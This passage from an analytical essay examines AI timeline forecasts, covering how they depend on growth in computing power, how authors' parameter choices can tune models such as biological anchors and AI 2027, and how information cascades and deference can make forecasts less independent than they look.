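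Survey forecasts depend on computing power only to the extent that respondents consider it when they answer. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But the five answers were fairly close together, which "cuts against a common narrative" that cheap computing is the dominant input. Suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

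Older surveys are also mixed. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), experts gave more than a 75% chance that a rapid growth trend in training computation would last another ten years. About half thought unlimited computation would at least double the rate of progress. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012 and 2013 survey of experts, 37% of respondents named faster hardware among the main contributors to human-level AI, compared with 48% for cognitive science.

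Superforecasters' own dates seem to depend much less on computing power. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* put superforecasters' tournament answers about spending, hardware and algorithms into Epoch AI's model, which gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. For the tournament's experts, the model gave 65%, while their own estimate was 16%.

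| Method | Where growth in computation enters | Dependence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Explicit input | Strong | The date is when somebody can afford the training run |
| Direct Approach | Explicit input | Strong | It changes the requirement but keeps the same kind of calculation |
| AI Futures Model | Explicit input | Strong | All three of its anchors use one forecast of effective compute |
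| Time-horizon extrapolation | Hidden driver of a fitted trend | Strong | Horizons and computation grew together until 2025 |
| Davidson's prior | One of three ways of counting trials | Partial | Without it, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from about 8% to 6% |
| Researcher surveys | What respondents have in mind | Partial | Respondents rank cheap computing first, but only narrowly |
| Prediction platforms | What participants have in mind | Partial, on thin evidence | Metaculus users list a war over Taiwan and an AI bust as factors, and either would cut the supply of chips |
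| Superforecasters' direct answers | What respondents have in mind | Weak | Their dates are far later than their own inputs imply |
| Roodman's curve, Erdil's economic phases, counts of insights | Nowhere | Weak | They use only economic output or past discoveries |

Agreement between a method that depends heavily on assumptions about computing power and one that depends little on them would be good protection against an error in those assumptions. There was little such agreement in 2026. The AI Futures Project, extrapolated time horizons and the prediction platforms mostly gave dates between 2027 and the early 2030s, while the outside-view models had medians of 2047 or later.

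### What a slowdown would do to the dates

Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a figure that combines 3.6-fold growth in computation with a threefold gain from algorithms. If transformative AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as developers have now, they would reach that amount in about 2.9 years at this rate. If growth in computation falls to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and developers would need about 4.6 years.

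| Effective compute still needed | Years at 10.7-fold growth | Years at 4.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 1 million times as much | 5.8 | 9.2 |

A slowdown pushes back every forecast that uses this calculation. Three forecasters who all think a thousandfold increase remains would all predict late 2029 before the slowdown and mid-2031 after it. Their agreement on 2029 can't reveal the error, because they would agree on that date whether or not growth was about to slow.

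The table also shows that faster growth in computation brings forecasters' dates closer together, even when their estimates of how much more is needed stay the same. If one forecaster thinks AI needs a tenfold increase and another thinks it needs a millionfold increase, their dates are 4.9 years apart when computation grows 10.7-fold a year and 7.7 years apart when it grows 4.5-fold a year. Some of the closeness among recent dates may therefore come from rapid growth in computation rather than from agreement about what AI requires.

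The timing of a slowdown also matters. If growth continues at 10.7-fold a year for two more years and then drops to 4.5-fold, the thousandfold increase takes 3.4 years instead of 4.6. The AI Futures Project's dates in 2027 depend mostly on chips that companies already have or have ordered, whereas a date in the late 2030s depends on another decade of growth.

### Will the growth last?

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year) since August 2024. The record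 for electrical power has doubled every ten months.

The leading developers have grown faster than the industry. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. They can outpace the industry only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Their combined share was about 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which their computation quadruples each year while the world's triples. Starting from 20%, they would use about 80% of the world's AI computation within five years.

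After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A forecaster who extends today's growth rate far into the 2030s is therefore assuming something close to the transformative AI they are trying to predict. But Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips, and newer chips would be better.

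Money could become a limit sooner. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown 23%. Epoch AI calculated that if these trends continued, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

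So far lenders seem willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. However, the lenders were relying on more than Anthropic, because the chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for chips. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion charged 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt, partly because they would be repaid last.

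Power supply and construction capacity take longer to expand than budgets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, found that training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by then if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

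Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a more pessimistic forecast of growth in computing power. A developer can rent a few chips almost immediately, but a data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computation adds about a year of delay, which would push OpenAI's first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The estimate used a starting growth rate of 2.2-fold a year for OpenAI's stock of computation. OpenAI's spending has since grown threefold a year, so the predicted slowdown is not yet visible.

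Developers have also been getting more computation by training for longer. The length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI credits this with about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training computation would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, unless developers compensated by using more chips.

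Other forecasts put the slowdown a little later. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without enormous commercial success, and that natural text will also run short. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI computation will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work, so it is not an independent check on the hardware forecast in the AI Futures Model.

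### How time horizons would respond

Whitfill and colleagues modeled what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computation. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then

(λ/β) × the growth rate of experimental compute,

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, a lasting cut of one half in the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

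They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in training computation. Time horizons rose with computation at a similar rate in both families but showed signs of leveling off in the largest models. If the leveling off is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by about seven years instead of two. The researchers don't consider two families decisive.

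Progress in 2026 fits this model poorly. METR's November estimate has time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, nearly twice the growth rate that Whitfill and colleagues used. Under their proportional rule, that pace would require computation to grow about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's spending figures, adjusted for cheaper chips, suggest it grew only four- or fivefold. METR had switched to harder tasks, so the two horizon trends aren't strictly comparable, but something other than computation probably sped up progress as well. At METR's latest pace, models would reach a one-month horizon in September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins.

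### Does algorithmic progress need more computation?

The 4.6-year wait in the earlier example assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year after hardware growth slows. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model, its yearly gain falls from threefold to about 1.4-fold. Effective compute then grows 2.1-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes about 9.2 years. The wait would double, so whether algorithmic progress depends on hardware growth matters more than most of the details that forecasters argue about.

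Developers may also need large training runs to benefit from better algorithms they already have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct, at the scale of 2023's models, to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from older network designs to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A developer whose computing power stopped growing would get much less from such innovations.

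*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training computation. If computation stops growing in this model, AI capabilities eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms become. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the same history. Researchers may have developed algorithms that favor large training runs because computation was growing so quickly. If it stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work at a fixed scale, but nobody knows how many they would find.

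AI systems that do research might also make up for scarce computing power. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude a "software-only singularity," in which AI improves algorithms fast enough to sustain explosive progress without more chips. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes that possibility harder to dismiss. But Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year at the time, so we can't tell from its experience what AI systems would achieve with a fixed amount.

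### Shared error or shared knowledge?

A shared assumption is a problem only if it might be wrong. Two navigators who use the same accurate reading of a ship's speed can still check each other's estimates of the distance to port. Similarly, if computation drives AI progress, forecasting methods that all assume this can still corroborate one another on how much computation AI needs.

The record since 2020 supports this reply. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI has improved largely through computation, as Cotra expected, and that no new paradigm has made effective compute useless as a measure. Estimates of the requirement also come from different kinds of evidence. Cotra used the brain, Epoch AI used the statistics of text, and the AI Futures Project used the speed-up that programmers get from AI. A mistake about neurons would not affect the other two estimates, so it would be real corroboration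 if all three were similar.

But to check this, forecasters would have to compare how much computation their forecasts require, not just the dates. At current growth rates, two forecasts less than three years apart can differ in that requirement by a factor of nearly 1,000. The reply also applies only to the claim that computation drives progress. We can't tell from the past success of scaling whether the supply of computation will keep growing, because that depends on factories, power and credit.

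People can also agree about the cause of progress and still disagree about the date. Erdil half accepted the compute-based account but gave a date 27 years later than Cotra's. Müller and Bostrom's respondents disagreed about which approaches would lead to human-level AI, but those opinions had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave. Many respondents probably didn't base their dates on any view about the cause, in which case we can infer little about computation from agreement among those dates. It's also possible that the date doesn't depend on which approach succeeds.

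## Are models tuned to the answer their authors expected?

Two models with no inputs in common can still agree if their authors expected the same date. Authors choose their models' inputs, and where the evidence leaves room for judgment, their sense of a reasonable date can influence the choice.

### Small choices that add up

Statisticians call choices that the evidence leaves open "degrees of freedom." An invented model with three of them shows how much room they give. It starts in 2025 and calculates the wait for transformative AI as

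years = log<sub>10</sub>(R) / log<sub>10</sub>(C × A),

where R is how many times more effective compute the AI needs, C is the yearly growth in computation and A is the yearly gain from better algorithms. Suppose the evidence allows three values for each.

| Choice | R | C | A | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three early | 10<sup>10</sup> | 4 | 3 | 2034 |
| All three in the middle | 10<sup>12</sup> | 3 | 2 | 2040 |
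| Only the requirement late | 10<sup>14</sup> | 3 | 2 | 2043 |
| Only computation late | 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 | 2 | 2045 |
| Only algorithms late | 10<sup>12</sup> | 3 | 1.5 | 2043 |
| All three late | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2 | 1.5 | 2054 |

Each late choice moves the middle date by at most five years, but all three together move it by 14, to 2054. If the author picked each of the three values at random, all three would be late about 4% of the time. If the author leaned slightly toward late values, choosing them half the time instead of a third, this would happen about 12% of the time.

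The model has 27 possible combinations, and for any year from 2034 to 2054, at least one of them gives a date within about two years. If the author steered the model toward an expected date, the match is almost no evidence of when the AI will arrive, because the author could have matched a different date just as well.

Authors can tune a model to the answer they expected without being dishonest. An author who expects 2050 and gets 2034 will probably check the inputs, whereas one who gets 2052 may move on to writing the report. The checking may find real errors, but mostly those that moved the date away from what the author expected.

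### The charges against biological anchors

Cotra's model had many such choices, and a lot depended on its answer. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) noted that Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Cotra's report, had about $20 billion, and that the 169-page "informal" report would probably affect millions of dollars in funding.

The best-known attack on the method is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but nobody knows the other two.

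Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by then. They did in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought comparing computation was no better, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently.

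This objection is that biology is irrelevant to the compute requirement, and it applies even if the author had no expectations about the answer. But if biology doesn't determine the requirement, something else must have determined the number in the spreadsheet, and the author's expectations are an obvious candidate.

Nostalgebraist's criticism is closer to saying that the model allows too much freedom. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten takes the broader point to be that a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two parameters, and that many of Cotra's values were rough guesses. Alexander never fully understood the specific objection about hardware, since every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth. He still thinks the broader point is correct, because one weakly supported parameter turned out to determine the forecast date.

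Kokotajlo said he went through Cotra's spreadsheet and changed each parameter to the value he thought was right, which gave a median of about 2030. A critic answered that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, its users should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters they like. Kokotajlo replied that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way around. But he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he embraced this because a model helps him state and refine what he already thinks.

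| Whose inputs | Median from Cotra's model |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | about 2030 |
| Cotra | 2052 |
| Superforecasters, with Cotra's training requirements | around 2090 |

The model's structure therefore allows a range of about 60 years. Its agreement with the researcher survey in 2021 depended on whose numbers went into it.

Yudkowsky's essay also includes a defense of Open Philanthropy's method. In Alexander's paraphrase, reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, Open Philanthropy's representative answers that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. A stable date would be some reassurance that the estimate doesn't shift with prevailing opinion. But the people who ran that test already knew the method's 2020 result, and they had to decide what inputs an earlier forecaster would have used.

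### Did social pressure choose the 2050s?

In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander blamed Cotra's late date on one bad estimate, the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader suggested in the comments that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less determined the answer already. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, the reader argued, she would have adjusted some other parameter until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deception.

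Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had used the only available study, so she had little freedom to choose another value. He added that even if she had adjusted the study's figure in the opposite direction, her date would still have been much too late.

He is mostly right about the evidence, but Cotra had some freedom. She also had a colleague's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 review, which found that the computation needed for a task halved every 13 to 36 months. In the simplified calculation used earlier, halving every 13 months gives 2037 and every 36 months gives 2042. An author under no pressure could have published a date about five years earlier by changing only this parameter, but could not have used those studies to justify the yearly tripling in efficiency that Epoch AI later measured.

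The reader's best evidence was Cotra's later update to her forecast. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that the second change requires evidence about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Yet she attributed the changes largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events. The reader argued that her update listed about five changes that shortened the timeline, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so the original model must have had several other places where a reasonable author could have chosen differently.

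Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for transformative AI. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough, since the resulting systems could automate the rest. She also came to think that such AI would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short training horizons more plausible. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

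Other changes were easier to check. Her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. At the growth rates Alexander and Crox attribute to these models, correcting it moves the date by only about two to two and a half years, so most of the ten-year change had other causes. Some benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecasters expected, although she was unsure how much that should count.

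Changing a forecast after more thought is not a sign of bias. The argument about automating AI research was a good one, and METR's later findings at Anthropic have made it look stronger. But it did not rest on any new observation that an outsider could check, and making it in 2020 would have had the same effect on the date.

Cotra was unusually open about the pressures on her forecast. A larger change to it would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to update too slowly. But most people around her believed in short timelines, and short timelines made their choice to work on AI risk look better. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too early.

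These pressures make it hard to know which way social influence pushed the original result. One prior commitment inside Cotra's organization was Karnofsky's 2016 claim that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was above 10%, and she chose the year 2036 to evaluate it. Her model's result was consistent with the claim, but so would be the result of almost any model with a median before the 2060s. The reader also conceded that her 2022 update came before ChatGPT, which caused the largest change in opinion, and that the social-pressure theory is worryingly hard to disprove.

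According to Astral Codex Ten, critics accused forecasters of choosing dates late enough that nobody could check them, and also of choosing dates early enough that the forecasters would live to benefit. Since such motives could explain any date, they are little help in judging a particular one. The stronger complaint is that Cotra's inputs left room for a wide range of dates, which is true whatever her motives were.

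### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal made a more technical version of the same criticism of the models behind *AI 2027*, after examining the code that the AI Futures Project had published with the scenario. The forecasters were predicting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

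One of their two models extended METR's time horizons. It gave substantial weight to ordinary exponential growth and about the same weight to a faster curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 months, then about 3.6, and so on. The sum of all these periods, however many there are, is

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. The table uses Lifland's threshold, a time horizon of ten working years at 80% reliability. The forecasters used the 15-minute start, and the figures leave out any help AI gives to research along the way.

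| Time horizon at the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 234 months |

Assuming the first AI was 60 billion times worse delays the exponential forecast by more than 13 years but the faster curve by only eight months. A Reddit user ran the project's simulation with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulation also included slower curves.

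As titotal acknowledged, a curve that reaches infinity at some date may still be a good approximation for a few years. But a forecast that hardly depends on how capable AI is today gets its date from the assumed acceleration, which the forecasters had set at exactly 10% with no range of uncertainty. Changing it to 5% raises the 37 months in the table to 51, and changing it to 15% lowers them to 28.

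Titotal also ran the model backward. Because the model assumes that AI speeds up research, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated a gain of only 3% to 30%. With the research speed-up included, the central version of the faster curve did not match METR's past data at all, and the "exponential" version, which the speed-up also bent upward, matched only loosely.

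A better fit to past data would not have determined the forecast date. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

The project's preferred model began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. A curve fitted to past scores gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation instead used each forecaster's own range, which was September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for his colleague. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed these judgments, but a reader of the write-up could easily have thought the dates came from the data.

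### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration because titotal had shown that, if it supported either conclusion, it supported the opposite one. They also agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of the model. Lifland's revised version, already online when the critique appeared, treated the 10% figure as uncertain and moved the median dates for a superhuman coder to 2029 and 2030. It still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

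They did not accept the main conclusion, arguing that data don't exist for many of the factors that will affect the date and that leaving them out is also a choice. They considered their model the "least bad" one available and invited others to build a better one. Their main reason for expecting acceleration was that steady doubling never produces an infinite time horizon. Titotal found this conceptual argument unconvincing, but it doesn't depend on how well a curve fits 11 points.

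Lifland said he had tried not to adjust the parameters to support his existing beliefs but "probably implicitly did to some extent." He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

It also matters whether a forecast came before the model supporting it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. The timelines model came late in the project, when changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story, and the team used it mainly to explain their reasoning. One defender of the project similarly described the calculations as a check that the authors' view didn't contradict reasonable assumptions.

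Building a model to check whether a date is plausible is legitimate, and the check could have exposed a contradiction. But the model's agreement with that date can't count as a second forecast.

### Telling tuning from judgment

Forecasters can't avoid judgment, but they can limit how much the answer they expect influences it, for example by choosing parameters before seeing what date they give. Lifland did this for part of the later model. According to AXRP, he estimated the relative difficulty of different increases in task length, such as from one minute to five minutes and from 100 years to 500 years, without knowing what his estimates implied for the curve. He then chose the curve that best fit them. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* extended this approach to other parameters, with the exceptions described earlier.

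This kind of blinding doesn't make the answers correct, and it is only partial when the forecaster has worked with similar models for years and knows which answers lead to early dates. Lifland raised his weight on faster-than-exponential growth from 45% in the original model to about 90% in the later one, and the support for it is still mostly conceptual. He gives some weight to fitting past data but is unsure how much it deserves, because his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on that data.

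A published sensitivity test shows readers how far the date moves when each input changes, and so how much freedom the author had. Cotra discussed which parameters mattered most and published a spreadsheet that readers could alter. Even so, her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the typical forecast of 2026. Alexander thinks a formal test, with ranges for the rates of progress instead of fixed values, might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. It would also have widened the forecast, which would make a match with any other date less impressive.

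Inputs from outsiders are a stronger check, particularly when the outsiders don't know how their answers will be used. The superforecasters whose answers Hadshar put into Cotra's model came close to meeting that condition, since nobody could easily have steered them toward 2090. They forecast spending poorly, however, which shows that inputs can be wrong even when they aren't tuned. *AI 2027* includes a forecast from a separate team that used its own parameters in the same model. That team's median was 2032, compared with 2027 and 2028 for the project's own forecasts, and the gap is a fair indication of how much the choice of forecaster mattered.

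The last check is whether a forecaster's revisions follow evidence or prevailing opinion. Redwood Research's August 2025 update is easier to assess than Cotra's because it refers to a particular year of progress. After seeing GPT-5 and the other models released by then, its author roughly halved his probability of full automation of AI research within three years. Anyone can look at the same models and disagree. But many other forecasters also pushed their timelines back that year, so we can't tell from this revision whether he was following the evidence or prevailing opinion.

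The most useful cases are the rare ones where a model and prevailing opinion point in opposite directions. Lifland says the timelines model was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out. The change was only a year, but Kokotajlo made it even though he was about to publish a scenario with the earlier year in its title and the Metaculus date for AGI had recently moved earlier.

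## Do forecasters copy one another?

An author who tunes a model toward an expected date may well have got that date from other people's forecasts. Taking other forecasts into account is usually sensible, but if everyone does it, a long list of matching forecasts may rest on evidence from only one or two people.

### How following others hides evidence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another and see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. What economists call an information cascade begins when the next person's best choice is to follow the others, regardless of his or her own information.

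Suppose several forecasters announce in turn whether transformative AI will arrive before or after 2050. Each starts from even odds and privately studies some evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Ann goes first and says "before," as her evidence indicates. If Bob's evidence agrees, he also says "before." If it points to "after," it cancels out Ann's, so he tosses a coin.

Suppose Bob says "before." Carol can tell from the answers that Ann's evidence pointed to "before" and that Bob's probably did too, which puts the chance of arrival before 2050 at 75%. If Carol's own evidence points to "after," the chance falls only to 57%, and she still says "before." She would have said it whatever her evidence showed, so Dan learns nothing from her answer. He is therefore in the same position as Carol, and he and everyone after him will also say "before" whatever their own evidence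 shows.

If ten forecasters each reported only their own evidence and all answered "before", the probability that they were right would be above 99.9%. In the cascade, the probability after ten such answers is still only 75%. A long line of these forecasters settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, whereas a majority vote of 11 people who hadn't seen one another's answers would be wrong about 8% of the time. Following the others gives Carol the best chance of being right, but it deprives later forecasters of her evidence.

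The problem is worse when the first forecaster is respected. If everyone knows that Ann's evidence is even slightly better than their own, Bob follows her without tossing a coin, and the whole line relies on Ann's evidence alone. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) shows that the same thing happens if gathering evidence takes any effort, because Bob gains nothing by gathering his own. Gathering evidence about AI timelines takes a lot of effort, since forming an informed view can take hundreds of hours.

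The theory also predicts that cascades break easily, because they are based on so little evidence that one new public fact can outweigh it. A sudden collective shift after minor news would therefore suggest a cascade. Shifts after major news, such as those on prediction platforms in 2022, would happen with or without a cascade.

AI forecasters usually publish a year or a probability distribution, which gives readers more information than "before" or "after" would. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range, their choices generally converge on the right one. A forecaster with contrary evidence can move the date slightly, and readers who know how much weight the forecaster gave to other people can infer that evidence.

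Readers seldom know how much weight a forecaster gave to earlier forecasts. Suppose the first forecaster publishes 2050, and everyone after her has private evidence for 2040 but publishes the simple average of that date and all earlier forecasts. The second publishes 2045. The third averages 2050, 2045 and 2040, which also gives 2045, and so does every later average. After a hundred forecasts, 99 people agree on 2045 although all of them had evidence for 2040. The first date makes up half of each of their forecasts because everyone after the second forecaster counts it both directly and through the other forecasts it influenced.

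The forecasters could avoid this by publishing their independent impressions, meaning what each would believe before adjusting for other people's opinions. The average of all hundred would then be just after 2040.

### Whom people defer to

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline had formed an independent impression. He feared that the rest might be overconfident because they were treating one another's views as separate evidence when those views all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people." If people said whose views they were deferring to, readers could undo some of the double counting.

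That month, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often debate timelines, told Clarke whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

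Clarke also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors model in an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, and Yudkowsky in another with his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Open Philanthropy cluster included three of the five most-named people. Cotra alone must have been named at least as often as Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky combined.

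This supports the worry about a handful of sources, but many respondents named themselves, which counts against it if they were right about where their views came from. Clarke suggested that people with their own views had more reason to respond, because having such views is "cool." A commenter added that the survey might only show whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent later admitted that they may have called their view independent when it came largely from the views of people around them, including Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

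Other limitations make the results hard to interpret in either direction. Anyone on the forums could respond, so the sample probably isn't representative. Clarke didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name. Deferring to an argument is also hard to distinguish from checking it for yourself. He also suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to the popular ones, in which case there would be more deference than the answers show.

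However, the respondents mostly followed forecasts rather than publishing their own. Their deference shows how a few dates could spread through a community, but not that the people who published forecasts copied one another. To find that out, we need to look at where each forecast came from.

### A family tree of forecasts

Several of the ten forecasts in Epoch AI's 2023 review descend from others in the same list.

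| Forecast | Median year | What it took from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey | 2059 | Nothing known |
| Biological anchors | 2052 | Nothing known |
| Davidson's prior | after 2100 | Some versions use the biological anchors and Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 2040 | The biological anchors model, with new inputs |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | The survey, biological anchors and Davidson's prior |
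| Samotsvety | 2043 | A definition based on a Metaculus question and, for some members, priors like Davidson's |
| Metaculus | 2039 | Unknown, but users could read most of the others |

Four of these seven came from Open Philanthropy or its staff. In Epoch AI's weighted averages, biological anchors and Davidson's prior had 78% of the weight among the models, and Cotra and Karnofsky had 29% among the judgments. Those averages therefore relied heavily on one organization's research.

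Forecasters who drew on the same sources still reached different dates. Cotra and Karnofsky both used biological anchors, but their dates were 20 years apart, and Davidson borrowed some of Cotra's inputs but got a median after 2100. The surveyed researchers are also unlikely to have copied Cotra, because the survey's 2016 round had already given 2061, four years before her report, though she could have followed them.

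The Samotsvety forecast shows that several kinds of influence can shape one estimate. Samotsvety (2023) updated its forecast because "colleagues at Epoch" requested it for the review. Most of the eight forecasters had at least read a report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. But the members also spent time using the latest AI systems and considered whether the arguments that reached them were a biased selection. Their move to earlier dates could have come from this evidence as easily as from other people's forecasts.

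One of the eight nevertheless gave almost exactly the numbers that appear for Karnofsky in the review.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety forecaster | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Karnofsky, in the review | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 |

Only two of these figures, for 2060 and 2100, are Karnofsky's own. The rest come from Epoch AI's fitted curve. The forecaster may have adopted Karnofsky's two figures and filled in the rest in a similar way. Coincidence is also possible, since anyone who accepts those two figures will give something close to 44% by 2050. Even if this was copying, it had little effect on the group. The eight medians average 2041, and without this forecaster they average 2039. (Epoch AI combined the forecasts differently and got 2043.)

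### Shared people and money

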